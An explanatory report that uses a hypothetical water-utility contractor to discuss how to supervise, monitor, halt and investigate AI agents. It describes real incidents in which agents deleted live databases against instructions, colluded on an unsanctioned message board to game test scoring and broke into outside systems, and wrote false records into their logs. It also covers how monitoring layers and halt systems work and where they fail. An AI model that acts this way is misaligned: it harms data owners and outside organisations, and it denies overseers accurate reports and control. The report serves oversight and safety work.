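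A contractor can replay a logged task to test what caused an agent's decision. If the agent removed the restart delay after reading the manual, the contractor can restore the original files and run the task 20 times with the manual unchanged and 20 times with its hidden line deleted. If the delay disappears in 18 runs with the line and in none without it, the line is almost certainly the cause. Nobody could repeat a human engineer's decision in this way, because the engineer would remember the first occasion and know that something had gone wrong.

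Forty welders need 40 test welds, but one trial can cover 40 identical agents working on the same kind of station. Because the agents are identical, they also risk failing in the same way, so a contractor that avoids 39 trials should use some of the saved effort to make the remaining one more thorough.

Finally, an organisation can return an agent to its previous configuration within minutes if the vendor still offers the old model, whereas undoing a person's bad habit may take months. However, rolling back the agent doesn't undo its work. Programs it has changed stay that way until someone restores them, and water released from a reservoir can't be recovered.

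### Should the contractor change the tests or limit the agent's use?

A better test is enough when the trial can reproduce the problem about as often as it will occur at work. Limits on use are necessary when the failure is too rare to measure, when an attacker can choose the circumstances, or when the agent may behave differently outside the trial. Uneven ability therefore calls mainly for better testing, and the absence of deterrence calls almost entirely for limits. The other differences need some of both.

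| Difference | Useful change to the tests | Limit on use |
|---|---|---|
| Uneven ability | Separate results for each kind of task | No tasks of a kind that the agent hasn't passed |
| Evaluation awareness | Disguised tasks mixed in with ordinary requests | File permissions that don't depend on good conduct |
| Gaming of scores | Extra checks that the agent has never seen | No write access to the tests or the marking software |
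| Correlated failure | Planted faults, counting those that every checker misses | At least one check that doesn't use a language model |
| Hidden instructions | Manuals containing misleading text | Checked documents only, and no route to a live controller |
| No fear of losing a licence | Little that would help | A stop control and an account that an engineer can disable |

A contractor that applied every possible limit would have an agent that could do nothing useful. An agent that can read only checked documents will sometimes lack the manual it needs, and an engineer will have to find and check it. That extra work seems justified when the agent's output affects a town's water supply. For an internal program that draws charts of pump running times, the contractor could reasonably let the agent search the web and accept a few mistakes.

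After good results, the contractor should also relax some limits sooner than others. If the agent handles 300 varied tasks on linked pumps without a harmful error, the contractor has a sound reason to add that work to its authorised scope, with an engineer still reviewing each change. Resisting 300 hidden instructions shows only that the agent resists those 300. The contractor should still keep it away from the live controllers, because attackers choose their instructions deliberately and won't limit themselves to the ones in the trial.

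## How can people supervise agents that produce more than they can check?

So far, the contractor plans to have an engineer review every change the agent drafts. This is manageable at 500 changes a year, or about two each working day. But agents can work through the night, and several copies can work on different stations at once. If the contractor takes on more utilities and its agents start drafting 40 changes a day, the same engineers can't read them all carefully. The contractor then has to choose which changes people review, or limit how many the agents draft.

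### Four modes of supervision

People can approve each action before the agent takes it, review each finished result, review a sample of the results, or step in when an alarm goes off. The right choice depends mainly on how much harm an error could do and whether anyone could undo it in time.

| Mode | Where it fits | Example at the pumping stations | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | An action could do immediate or lasting harm | Loading a program onto a live controller, if the contractor ever allowed it | Frequent requests turn approval into a habit |
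| Review each result | Harm occurs only if someone uses a faulty result | Drafting a change to a pump program | Every result takes up an engineer's time |
| Review a sample | Errors are cheap and easy to correct | Charts of pump running times | Most errors get through |
| Step in on alarms | People can undo the actions, and software can recognise trouble | Long test runs on an isolated simulator | Nobody notices a failure that sets off no alarm |

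People who must approve each of an agent's actions soon stop reading the requests, so this method is less safe than it sounds. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved 93% of the agent's permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, which is part of the problem, because an engineer who has just approved 30 harmless commands may not read the next one.

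Users also change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude Code run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does in response to one message. Experienced users seem to have replaced routine approvals with watching the agent and stepping in. The figures don't show whether they interrupted at the right moments, and people who use a tool for hundreds of sessions may differ from those who stop earlier.

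On long tasks, approving actions one by one can fail even if the engineer reads every request. The OpenAI model that worked around a security scanner did so in steps that could each look acceptable alone. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) concludes that a supervisor must also ask what a sequence of actions is working towards. An engineer could separately approve a new start level, a longer sensor delay and a quieter alarm in a pump program without realising that together they allow an overflow.

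Supervisors who wait for an alarm may also step in too late to undo an action, as another incident with the same model shows. OpenAI had told the model to post an experiment's results only to Slack, an internal messaging service. The model got around its restrictions and posted them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. OpenAI quickly closed the posting, but other researchers had already seen the method and begun to use it. The contractor should therefore block irreversible actions, such as publishing a utility's network plans, or require approval for them beforehand.

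One job can combine several modes of supervision. The agent might run simulations freely, with an alarm if it tries to reach another network, while an engineer reviews every program it proposes to keep.

### What happened when a company doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling each engineer's output with AI. The study's measure was the pull request, a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it becomes part of the product.

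Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-written. AI use may not explain the whole rise. He and colleagues compared developers who used AI with coworkers in the same months, and their main estimate was about a 1.5-fold increase.

The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company coped mostly by changing how it reviewed code:

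| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number approved without comment per reviewer roughly doubled. This suggests that reviewers had a fairly fixed amount of attention and spread it over more pull requests, although a reviewer can also read carefully and approve without commenting.

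Despite this, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, since teams usually notice quickly when a change breaks the product. He and colleagues also looked for bug fixes that developers opened within two weeks of an AI-written change and found no excess, although they could only roughly match fixes to changes.

But reversions measure only the faults that somebody noticed and chose to fix by undoing the change. A team may repair a fault with a new change instead, because undoing the old one would remove a useful feature. Reversions also miss code that works today but nobody will understand in three years. He and colleagues note that reversions miss defects and incidents, and that they form a smaller share of the total simply because the total has grown.

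Reversions would be an even weaker measure at the pumping stations. A program that doesn't check for frozen level readings can run perfectly for years, until a sensor freezes. If the contractor counted only reversions, it would record that program as a success until there was a flood.

The company is also unusual in having generous AI budgets and many new code repositories, so other companies may gain less. Its experience with reviewers probably applies more widely. He and his colleagues advise companies to set targets for how much code people review and how deeply, to decide in advance which changes can skip human review, and to track the code that nobody reads.

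### How many faults can eight reviews a day stop?

Suppose the contractor's agents make 40 changes a day and 2% of them are faulty, which is 0.8 faults a day on average. Its reviewers can check eight changes a day and catch 70% of the faults in those eight. The number of faults that get through each day is

*F* × (1 − *s* × *c*)

where *F* is the number of faults produced each day, *s* is the share of them in the changes that people review, and *c* is the share of those that reviewers catch.

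If reviewers pick eight changes at random, they see a fifth of the faults and let through 0.8 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.69 faults a day. If they pick the eight riskiest changes, and these contain half the faults, they let through 0.8 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.52 a day.

| Arrangement | Faults let through each day | In a year of 250 working days |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 0.80 | 200 |
| Eight changes at random | 0.69 | 172 |
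| Sixteen at random, read hastily, with half the catch rate | 0.69 | 172 |
| The eight riskiest changes | 0.52 | 130 |
| All 40 changes, with five times as much review time | 0.24 | 60 |
| Agents limited to eight changes a day, all reviewed | 0.05 | 12 |

Choosing changes to review according to their risk prevents 42 more faults a year than choosing them at random, and takes no more review time. It still lets through a fault every two days, which would be unacceptable for programs that control pumps. Reviewing twice as many changes half as well prevents no more faults, so a manager who sets a target for the number of reviews may get more approvals without improving safety.

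Limiting the agents' output is the most effective arrangement in the table, but it is also the least popular because it gives up four fifths of that output. It is still the right choice for work where a fault could flood a street. Sampling isn't an option where a licensed engineer must seal the work, because the engineer's responsible charge covers all of it.

Better automatic checks can raise the limit. If a simulator catches half of the faults in all 40 changes before anyone reads them, and reviewers still check the riskiest eight, the daily figure falls from 0.52 to 0.26, which is almost as good as reviewing everything. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the remaining faults are as easy to find as the ones the simulator caught, and a simulator will tend to catch the obvious ones.

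Choosing which changes to check based on risk helps only if the ranking is good. The contractor could prioritize changes that affect alarms or several stations, changes to unfamiliar equipment, and unusually large changes. Software that compares the files can identify most of these. A change shouldn't rank lower because the agent calls it "minor", since an agent that has misunderstood a change will probably describe it wrongly too.

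Reviewers should also check a few changes at random. If they only read the changes they consider risky, they will never learn that they have ranked the others wrongly. Suppose that each day they check the six riskiest changes, which hold 40% of the faults, and two of the remaining 34 at random. About 0.56 faults a day get through, compared with 0.52 if they check the eight riskiest. That is one more fault every 28 days. In return, the contractor gets about 500 random checks a year on work that nobody would otherwise have read.

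### Why reviewers trust output they should question

The 70% catch rate is the most doubtful number in the calculation, because it can fall without anyone noticing. People tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when they could have found the right answer alone, which psychologists call automation bias.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 breast X-rays with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and only 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to about 46%.

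In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) found a similar pattern among people with no special training. They let participants consult an AI assistant on reasoning problems and secretly controlled whether it was right. Compared with people working alone, participants with the assistant were 25 percentage points more accurate when it was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Neither experiment involved engineers reviewing programs, who can run tests as well as rely on judgement, so the size of the effect at the pumping stations could be quite different.

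*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI in open-source projects were closed without an explicit review. Contributors who did not own the code they were changing got such requests approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. One would expect the reverse, because non-owners know the code less well. But they may have used AI mainly for easy changes, which would partly justify the quicker, lighter review.

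*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI. The rate for changes with traces of AI was typically 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. The rate was below 30% for "fleet operators", the contributors whose work showed the strongest signs of automation. Their rate was only about 50% even in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so a good part of the difference comes from who these people are or what they work on.

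The contractor can protect its catch rate by changing the order in which reviewers read the material. Before opening the agent's draft, the reviewer reads the request and writes down which parts of the program should change and which must stay the same. The reviewer then compares the draft with that list and reads the agent's explanation last. This adds a few minutes to each review but gives the reviewer an independent opinion to compare with the agent's.

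It should also keep testing reviewers with planted faults after the agent starts work, with a safeguard that stops anyone from releasing those faults. If reviewers find 28 of 40 planted faults, the measured catch rate is 70%, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 82%. Airport security managers test staff in much the same way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary bags.

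### Watching every run automatically

Software can monitor all of the agents' work, including the parts that people have no time to read. The simplest monitors apply fixed rules, such as raising an alarm when an agent opens a file outside its scope. AI developers also use models to look for misconduct that no fixed rule describes.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes four automated layers followed by a response from people. The lowest layer is a set of activation probes, small programs that check for warning signs in a model's internal activity. The three layers above it are a model that reviews the activity, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current activity inside the company, and has people try to defeat the monitors.

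Layering checks saves money because the cheap ones can cover everything and the expensive ones run only on what seems suspicious. In an invented example, agents take 10,000 steps a day. A cheap check flags 200 of them, a reviewing model forwards 20 of those, and an investigating agent forwards four, which a person can easily read. But each layer can dismiss a real problem. If each of the three forwards 90% of the real problems it receives, only about 73% reach a person (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

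OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring increases its use of computing power by about a fifth (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). A similar increase would probably cost the contractor much less than paying enough engineers to read every log.

A monitor also has to be accurate enough that people keep answering its alarms. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) had several models read other agents' logs that human reviewers had already labelled. They allowed each model false alarms on 5% of the logs without misbehaviour. The best models then caught nearly all cases of agents cheating on their tasks and about 80% of cases of agents hiding their true ability.

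These are good results, but most alarms would still be false if misconduct is rare. Suppose the contractor's agents produce 40 logs a day and one in 100 contains misconduct. Over 100 working days, that makes 4,000 logs, 40 of them with misconduct. A monitor that catches 80% of those 40 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 3,960 would raise 32 true alarms and 198 false ones. Only about one alarm in seven would be real, and an engineer who has dismissed six false alarms in a row may well dismiss a real one.

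The contractor could require stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but it would then miss more misconduct. Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested aren't suitable when nearly every case must be caught, but are very useful for estimating how common misconduct is. The contractor could therefore use a model to check whether its agents leave their scope more often this month than last, and rely on file permissions to prevent the worst cases.

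Two other models refused to assess the logs. A contractor that uses a model as a monitor should count a log as unread, not clean, if the model refuses to assess it or crashes.

Monitors can also fail on the same cases as the agents they watch, because similar models make correlated errors. Training a model to avoid setting off a monitor may teach it to hide misconduct rather than avoid it. OpenAI therefore treats monitoring without encouraging evasion as a separate problem.

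In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) tested OpenAI's system as it stood on July 21, 2026, and found several gaps. OpenAI has since changed the system, and according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, the company now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools. The contractor has far fewer people to test its own monitors than OpenAI does, so it should assume they have gaps too.

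### Stopping an agent

An alarm is useful only if someone can stop the agent. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how OpenAI stops a job. The monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room, and the job is marked as stopped. A model needs permission from the software that runs it each time it produces more output, so the software refuses the stopped job's next request. There is a delay because the software stores recent permissions for a short time instead of checking each one afresh. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate.

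The system also fails closed. If Control Room crashes, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs Control Room covers until it is working again. An agent therefore can't escape control by disabling the system, because that would stop the agent too.

Thirty-five seconds is fast for a person, but an agent that runs a command every two seconds could complete 17 more in that time. Refusing further output also may not end a program that the agent has already started on another machine. A halt system therefore limits the damage from a long series of actions, but offers little protection when a single command can do the harm.

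The contractor can build a smaller version. Each agent's account could need a new permission every minute, and a simple program would grant it only while the monitors are running and nobody has pressed stop. Stopping an agent when no permission arrives is safe here because the agent only drafts changes, and the pumps keep running on their existing programs. The same rule would be dangerous in the pump controller, where a sudden stop could cause a flood.

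People must also feel free to use the control. Any engineer or operator who sees something wrong should be able to stop an agent without asking a manager or proving a fault first. A mistaken stop delays drafting by an hour or two. If people have to justify every stop, they will tend to wait for more evidence while the agent carries on.

### How an agent earns and loses latitude

Anthropic's figures suggest that users give an agent more freedom as they get used to it. Familiarity is a poor reason to do so, because an engineer may become comfortable with an agent without ever checking its work properly. The organisation, rather than the individual engineer, should decide how much freedom the agent gets on each kind of task and record the evidence for that decision.

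Suppose the contractor wants to review only a sample of the charts and summaries the agent produces, instead of all of them. It could first require 299 different results in a row to pass review without a serious error, which would support the claim that the agent's rate of serious errors is below 1%. At eight reviews a day, that takes about seven and a half weeks. The same record would not justify reviewing only a sample of the agent's changes to pump programs, where one serious error in 100 could be far too many.

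Review of an agent's work should tighten much faster than it loosens, because a week of unnecessary review wastes some time, but too little review of a bad agent could flood a street. One serious error, a rising fault rate in the random checks, or a change to the configuration could each return a task to full review the same day. The contractor should also reduce the agents' workload when a reviewer is ill or on holiday, because otherwise the mode of supervision changes without anyone deciding to change it.

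OpenAI restricted its long-running model and then restored its freedom in this way. After pausing staff access, OpenAI added a monitor that follows a whole session. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI then replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity.

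OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the following weeks. It had deliberately set the monitor to interrupt too often at first, and reduced the unnecessary interruptions later. That order makes sense because false alarms are easier to count than missed misconduct. The evidence is encouraging but thin, since OpenAI replayed only a small set of cases and judged the severity itself.

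### What supervisors need to know

Alenezi cites research on automation since the 1980s, which suggests that supervision should go to experienced staff rather than junior staff, even if the agent does the difficult part. When a machine takes over routine work, the person in charge has to act mainly when it fails in an unfamiliar situation, which demands more skill than the routine did. Supervisors can also rely on a machine that is wrong or ignore one that is right.

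Supervisors can't easily judge their own performance. Alenezi cites a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools from early 2025 but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Current agents are much better, and the company that He and colleagues studied clearly produced more with them, so the slowdown may be out of date. The programmers' misjudgment is still a good reason to test reviewers with planted faults instead of asking how confident they are.

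Mahmoud (2026), in *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education*, uses the term "comprehension debt" for the gap between what a team can produce with AI and what it can later explain, test, modify and justify. The gap may cause no trouble until someone has to fix what the team produced, for example when a pump program fails at night and nobody on duty understands it.

Mahmoud proposes that learners demonstrate four things about work they did with AI, and the contractor could ask the same of the engineer who approves an agent's change:

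- **Explain.** Why does the second pump start two minutes after the first?
- **Verify.** What happens if the level reading freezes while both pumps are running? The engineer designs the test without the agent.
- **Modify.** Add a third pump, a month later and without AI.
- **Account.** Which parts did the agent write, and why did the engineer accept them?

A delayed modification is probably the hardest of these to fake, because an engineer who only skimmed the program will struggle to change it. But the proposals come from a review of teaching research, mostly on students, and nobody has yet shown that they make working engineers better supervisors.

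Reviewers also need to practise on a mixture of good and bad work, because a reviewer who practised only on bad programs would learn to reject everything. Mahmoud recommends using output that is correct, obviously wrong, subtly wrong, plausible but wrong for the situation, and correct for the wrong reason. As an example of the last kind, a pump program might pass the frozen-sensor test only because an unrelated timer stops the pump. If someone later removes the timer, the protection disappears.

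Skills fade when people stop using them, which is why reactor operators must work a minimum number of shifts each quarter. The contractor could have every reviewer write one randomly chosen change a week without AI, so that nobody picks only the easy ones. It would lose a few hours of output but gain a human version to compare with the agent's. Junior engineers should do more of their work this way because they are still learning these skills.

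### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including those intended as safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. This requirement was due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone it. It now takes effect on December 2, 2027 for uses that the act lists, including water supply, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into certain products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts.

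Under Article 14, companies that supply a high-risk system must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

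An agent that only drafts pump programs for an engineer to approve may well fall outside these duties, because it isn't a component of the station. The duties would be much more likely to apply to an agent that adjusted the pumps' safety limits while they were running. A contractor working for a European utility should get legal advice before it lets an agent move from drafting programs to controlling pumps directly.

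The act sets no general limit on how much work one person may oversee. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance, it requires two competent people to confirm a match separately, but it has no similar rule for water systems. An organisation could therefore appoint a trained engineer with a stop button and still give them 40 changes a day to check. Regulators and courts would decide whether this counted as adequate support, and a contractor could answer them much better with a written calculation of its review capacity.

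## How should an incident involving an agent be investigated?

Even a well-supervised agent will sometimes cause harm, and the organisation then has to find out why. Suppose one of the contractor's agents drafts a routine change to a sewage pump's start level, and the new program no longer checks for a frozen level reading. An engineer approves the change. Five weeks later the sensor freezes during a storm, the pump never starts, and sewage floods a street. The contractor needs to know whether other stations have the same fault, and it wouldn't find out by disciplining the engineer or switching to another vendor's agent.

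### Why accident investigators don't assign blame

The international rules for investigating air accidents, Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, make prevention the only purpose of an investigation. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) establishes what happened, determines the probable cause and recommends changes. It can't fine an airline or suspend a pilot, and federal law keeps its conclusions out of lawsuits for damages. Since 2002, NIST has been able to investigate major building failures on similar terms.

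Courts and licensing boards still decide who was at fault, but in separate proceedings. Investigators depend on people describing their own mistakes, and few will do so if they could lose their jobs for it. US aviation applies the same reasoning to minor events. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it to a confidential NASA system within ten days can usually avoid a penalty.

The people around an agent need this protection, though the agent doesn't. The engineer who approved the pump program may be the only one who knows that the review took two minutes.

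Looking for someone to blame can also end an investigation too early. At the Lewiston reservoir, disciplining the employee who unplugged the network cable would not have added an alarm for frozen readings. The contractor should therefore choose an investigator who neither configured the agent nor approved the change, and leave any disciplinary decision to someone else.

### Stopping the agent and preserving the evidence

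Disabling the agent's account prevents new mistakes, but the faulty program is still running the pump, so an engineer has to restore the previous version or operate the station by hand. The contractor should also suspend every other agent with the same configuration until it knows whether they share the fault. The contractor shouldn't ask the agent to repair its own work, because the repair could overwrite the evidence.

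After a serious US air accident, the operator must preserve the wreckage and the flight recorders. For an agent, the equivalent evidence includes:

- the configuration, including the model version, settings, instructions, permissions and memory
- every document the agent could read, as it stood on the day
- the program before and after the change
- the complete log, including any copy the vendor holds
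- the review record, showing who approved the change and how much else that person had to check

The contractor should ask for the vendor's logs on the first day, since a vendor may delete them after a few weeks. It should keep its own logs for years, because a fault in a pump program can stay hidden that long. The investigator also needs a way to run the suspended configuration on an isolated computer.

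### Rebuilding the timeline

A timeline should start before the agent's run and include what people did. In the pumping-station example, it might look like this:

| Time | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| March 3 | An engineer copies an obsolete program into the station's folder | File history |
| April 14, 10:02 | The agent opens the obsolete program | Agent's log |
| April 14, 10:09 | The agent drafts the change, using the obsolete program as its starting point | Comparison of the files |
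| April 14, 15:40 | An engineer approves the draft, the nineteenth that day | Review record |
| May 19 | The sensor freezes and the well overflows | Station's alarm log |

The investigator should check the agent's log against records that the agent couldn't have altered. The timeline suggests several causes but doesn't show how much each one mattered.

### Rerunning the task to separate the causes

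To compare the possible causes, the investigator can replay the task with one thing changed at a time. Suppose the contractor runs the pump task 40 times in each of these arrangements, with invented results:

| Arrangement | Drafts without the frozen-reading check, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Original configuration | 14 |
| Previous model version | 13 |
| Obsolete program removed from the folder | 1 |
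| Added instruction to keep all sensor checks | 5 |

The obsolete file was the main cause, and the added instruction probably helps. Going back to the previous model would achieve little, since the difference between 14 and 13 could easily be chance. One draft written without the old file still lacked the check, so removing the file wouldn't completely solve the problem.

A failure that doesn't recur may just be uncommon. If the agent makes a mistake in 5% of runs, there is a 36% chance that it will get through 20 reruns without making it.

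The investigator checks permissions by asking whether anything would have stopped the agent from making the edit. In this case, the contractor had made the emergency cut-off code read-only but had not protected the frozen-reading check.

To investigate the supervision, the contractor could mix the faulty draft with ordinary ones and give them to ten engineers who don't know about the flood. If seven approve the faulty draft, retraining the original reviewer would do little good. If only one does, the investigator should look at the original reviewer's workload on the day of the review.

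The investigator then has to search for the same fault elsewhere. The investigator can run every program the agents have changed since March on a simulator, freeze the level reading and see which programs fail. This would be more reliable than searching the agents' logs for mentions of the obsolete file, which could miss copies under another name. The contractor should fix the failing programs before the next storm and tell the utility, the vendor and anyone else known to use a similar configuration.

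### Why an agent's own explanation is weak evidence

An investigator can also ask the agent why it removed the check. The model will generate a new explanation from the log and the question, which may not describe what caused the action. People misremember their reasons too, so air accident investigators compare pilots' accounts with flight recorder data.

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, July 30, 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic initially thought the models had believed these systems were part of a simulation, because the models repeatedly described them that way in their written reasoning. In September, Anthropic concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they wrote.

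Researchers took the tool results that one model, Claude Mythos 5, received during the incident and showed them one at a time to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly identified such signs in only about 1% of its actions. The model could recognise the evidence but seldom did so while pursuing its task. The researchers found no sign that it was knowingly misleading anyone.

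The wording of the question also affected the answer. When the researchers stopped the log at various points and asked Mythos 5 about real-world harm, it acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time, and 27% of the time when they described the question as a private note that the operators would not read. Anthropic considers the effect modest, but an investigator who asked only once could have received either answer.

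An agent's explanation is still useful when it suggests something to test. If the pump agent says it chose the obsolete program because the filename contained "final", the investigator can rename the file and run the task again.

### Deletions and outages in ordinary engineering work

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, whose platform lets people create software by describing it. Lemkin had told the agent to make no more changes, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then wrote that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin tried the restore function and recovered it.

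The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", but this doesn't identify which information led to the deletion. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones. This was a better remedy than a firmer instruction, which the agent might also have ignored.

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had caused a 13-hour service interruption in December 2025 by deleting and recreating the environment it was working on. Amazon instead blamed user error, saying that an engineer's account had broader permissions than intended and that any developer tool could have caused the same problem. It added that the interruption affected only a cost-reporting service in one of its two mainland China regions.

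The two accounts are compatible, since the agent could have chosen a destructive action that the permissions should have blocked. Amazon had good reason to fix the permissions, and it also introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems. But "user error" doesn't explain why the agent chose to delete the environment when a person might have repaired it. Rerunning the task could show how often the agent makes that choice, but Amazon reported no such test in its public reply.

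An April 2026 case at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, also involved excessive permissions. Its founder, Jer Crane, reported that a Cursor agent had deleted the company's live database and backups within seconds, using an access key it found in an unrelated file. The hosting company, Railway, later recovered the data. Crane blamed Railway's design as well as the agent, because the key allowed far more than its intended purpose required.

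These reports come from customers, employers and unnamed employees, and no independent investigator has published the full logs. They can't show how often agents delete things, or whether agents do so more often than people. But they suggest that an investigator should check early what the agent's account allowed it to do.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had been taking a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. Each had to exploit a weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. METR investigated the break-in with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the findings.

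On July 8, an agent set up an unsanctioned message board after concluding that it could not complete its task by legitimate means. More than 50 agents posted on it within hours, and they soon worked out how to produce the hidden text without doing the tasks. They mistakenly thought the scoring software would recognise this as cheating, so they spent days looking for ways to make their results seem legitimate.

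About 1,200 agents used the board between July 7 and 13, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason was to learn how the scoring worked. A single agent's log would have shown only part of this, so an investigator also needs the messages and files that agents share.

The agents also put false records of what a command had returned in more than 7% of the logs. The investigators found the examples they saw easy to notice, and they found no successful edits to the original logs from that week. Greenblatt reports that the agents were mostly trying to fool the scoring software and rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. The false records could still have misled an investigator who relied on the logs alone.

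The three investigators had unusually good access. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 logs, including the agents' raw reasoning, and let them talk to staff. They spent six days at OpenAI, according to the METR text reposted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had planned for two days but invited them back twice. The investigators took no payment.

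The investigators' agreement with OpenAI also prevented them from assessing its safeguards, the extent of the break-in or the planned remedies, all of which an accident investigator would examine. Almost all their data came from one week, although OpenAI has acknowledged that agents had used such message boards since May and that the compromise of its own systems continued after July 13. The investigation therefore provides good evidence of what the agents did that week, but very limited evidence of why OpenAI failed to prevent it.

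The investigators also could not rerun the main model, which accounted for roughly 95% of the activity, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and restricted access to it. These measures reduced the risk of further harm but ruled out experiments that could have separated the causes. The test itself was one likely cause. METR estimated that 30% to 40% of the target programs could not be exploited in the intended way, so many agents may have had no honest way to succeed.

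The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the logs, although that model had also played a small part in the attack. In one case, the model's summary did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively, and the investigators corrected it. A contractor would do better to use a model from a different developer and have people read the most important logs.

OpenAI could also redact the investigators' report, though the investigators stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted otherwise. METR needed OpenAI's permission to see anything, whereas the NTSB can subpoena records. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation.

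### Anthropic's assessment of four break-ins

Anthropic first searched about 141,000 logs of cybersecurity tests and found the three incidents it disclosed in July. The search, which used an AI agent, missed a set of logs. Staff discovered this in August while collecting material for METR, and the missed logs contained a fourth incident, from January.

The company then widened the search to about 481 million logs. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The contractor could avoid a similar gap by comparing its list of programs under review against an inventory of the controllers at every station.

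All four incidents had the same technical cause. An outside partner had built the tests, and a configuration error left them connected to the internet, although the models had been told they had no access. Their instructions also didn't specify which systems were in scope. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended.

Despite that shared cause, the models made different mistakes. The researchers investigated three incidents in depth by restarting the models from points in the logs with altered evidence:

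| Model | What it did | What the reruns showed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository; 15 outside systems installed it | Hints that the internet was real barely changed its actions; an unambiguous statement stopped the upload |
| Internal research model | Broke into outside accounts, then stopped after realising they were real | It continued the attack in most reruns, so stopping may have been luck |
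| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target | It attacked much less often when given clues that it lacked authorisation |

If the researchers had stopped investigating once they found the configuration error, they would have missed these differences. A clearer statement of authorisation would probably have helped with Opus 4.7, but Mythos 5 needed something stronger.

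Another experiment tested how long a reminder of the permitted scope remained effective. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three turns since reading it. Without a reminder, it never stopped. These reruns began partway through an attack, so the effect could be weaker in a task that starts normally. Still, the contractor can't assume that an instruction given at the start of a long job will be as effective at the end.

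The researchers could not find a single root cause in the models' training. They also recreated parts of the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models took harmful actions only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, so they might behave differently in a real system.

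Anthropic was still investigating its own product. It published the full Mythos 5 log so that others could check its analysis, and gave METR at least eight weeks to investigate independently, with access to staff and to logs from outside the period of the incidents.

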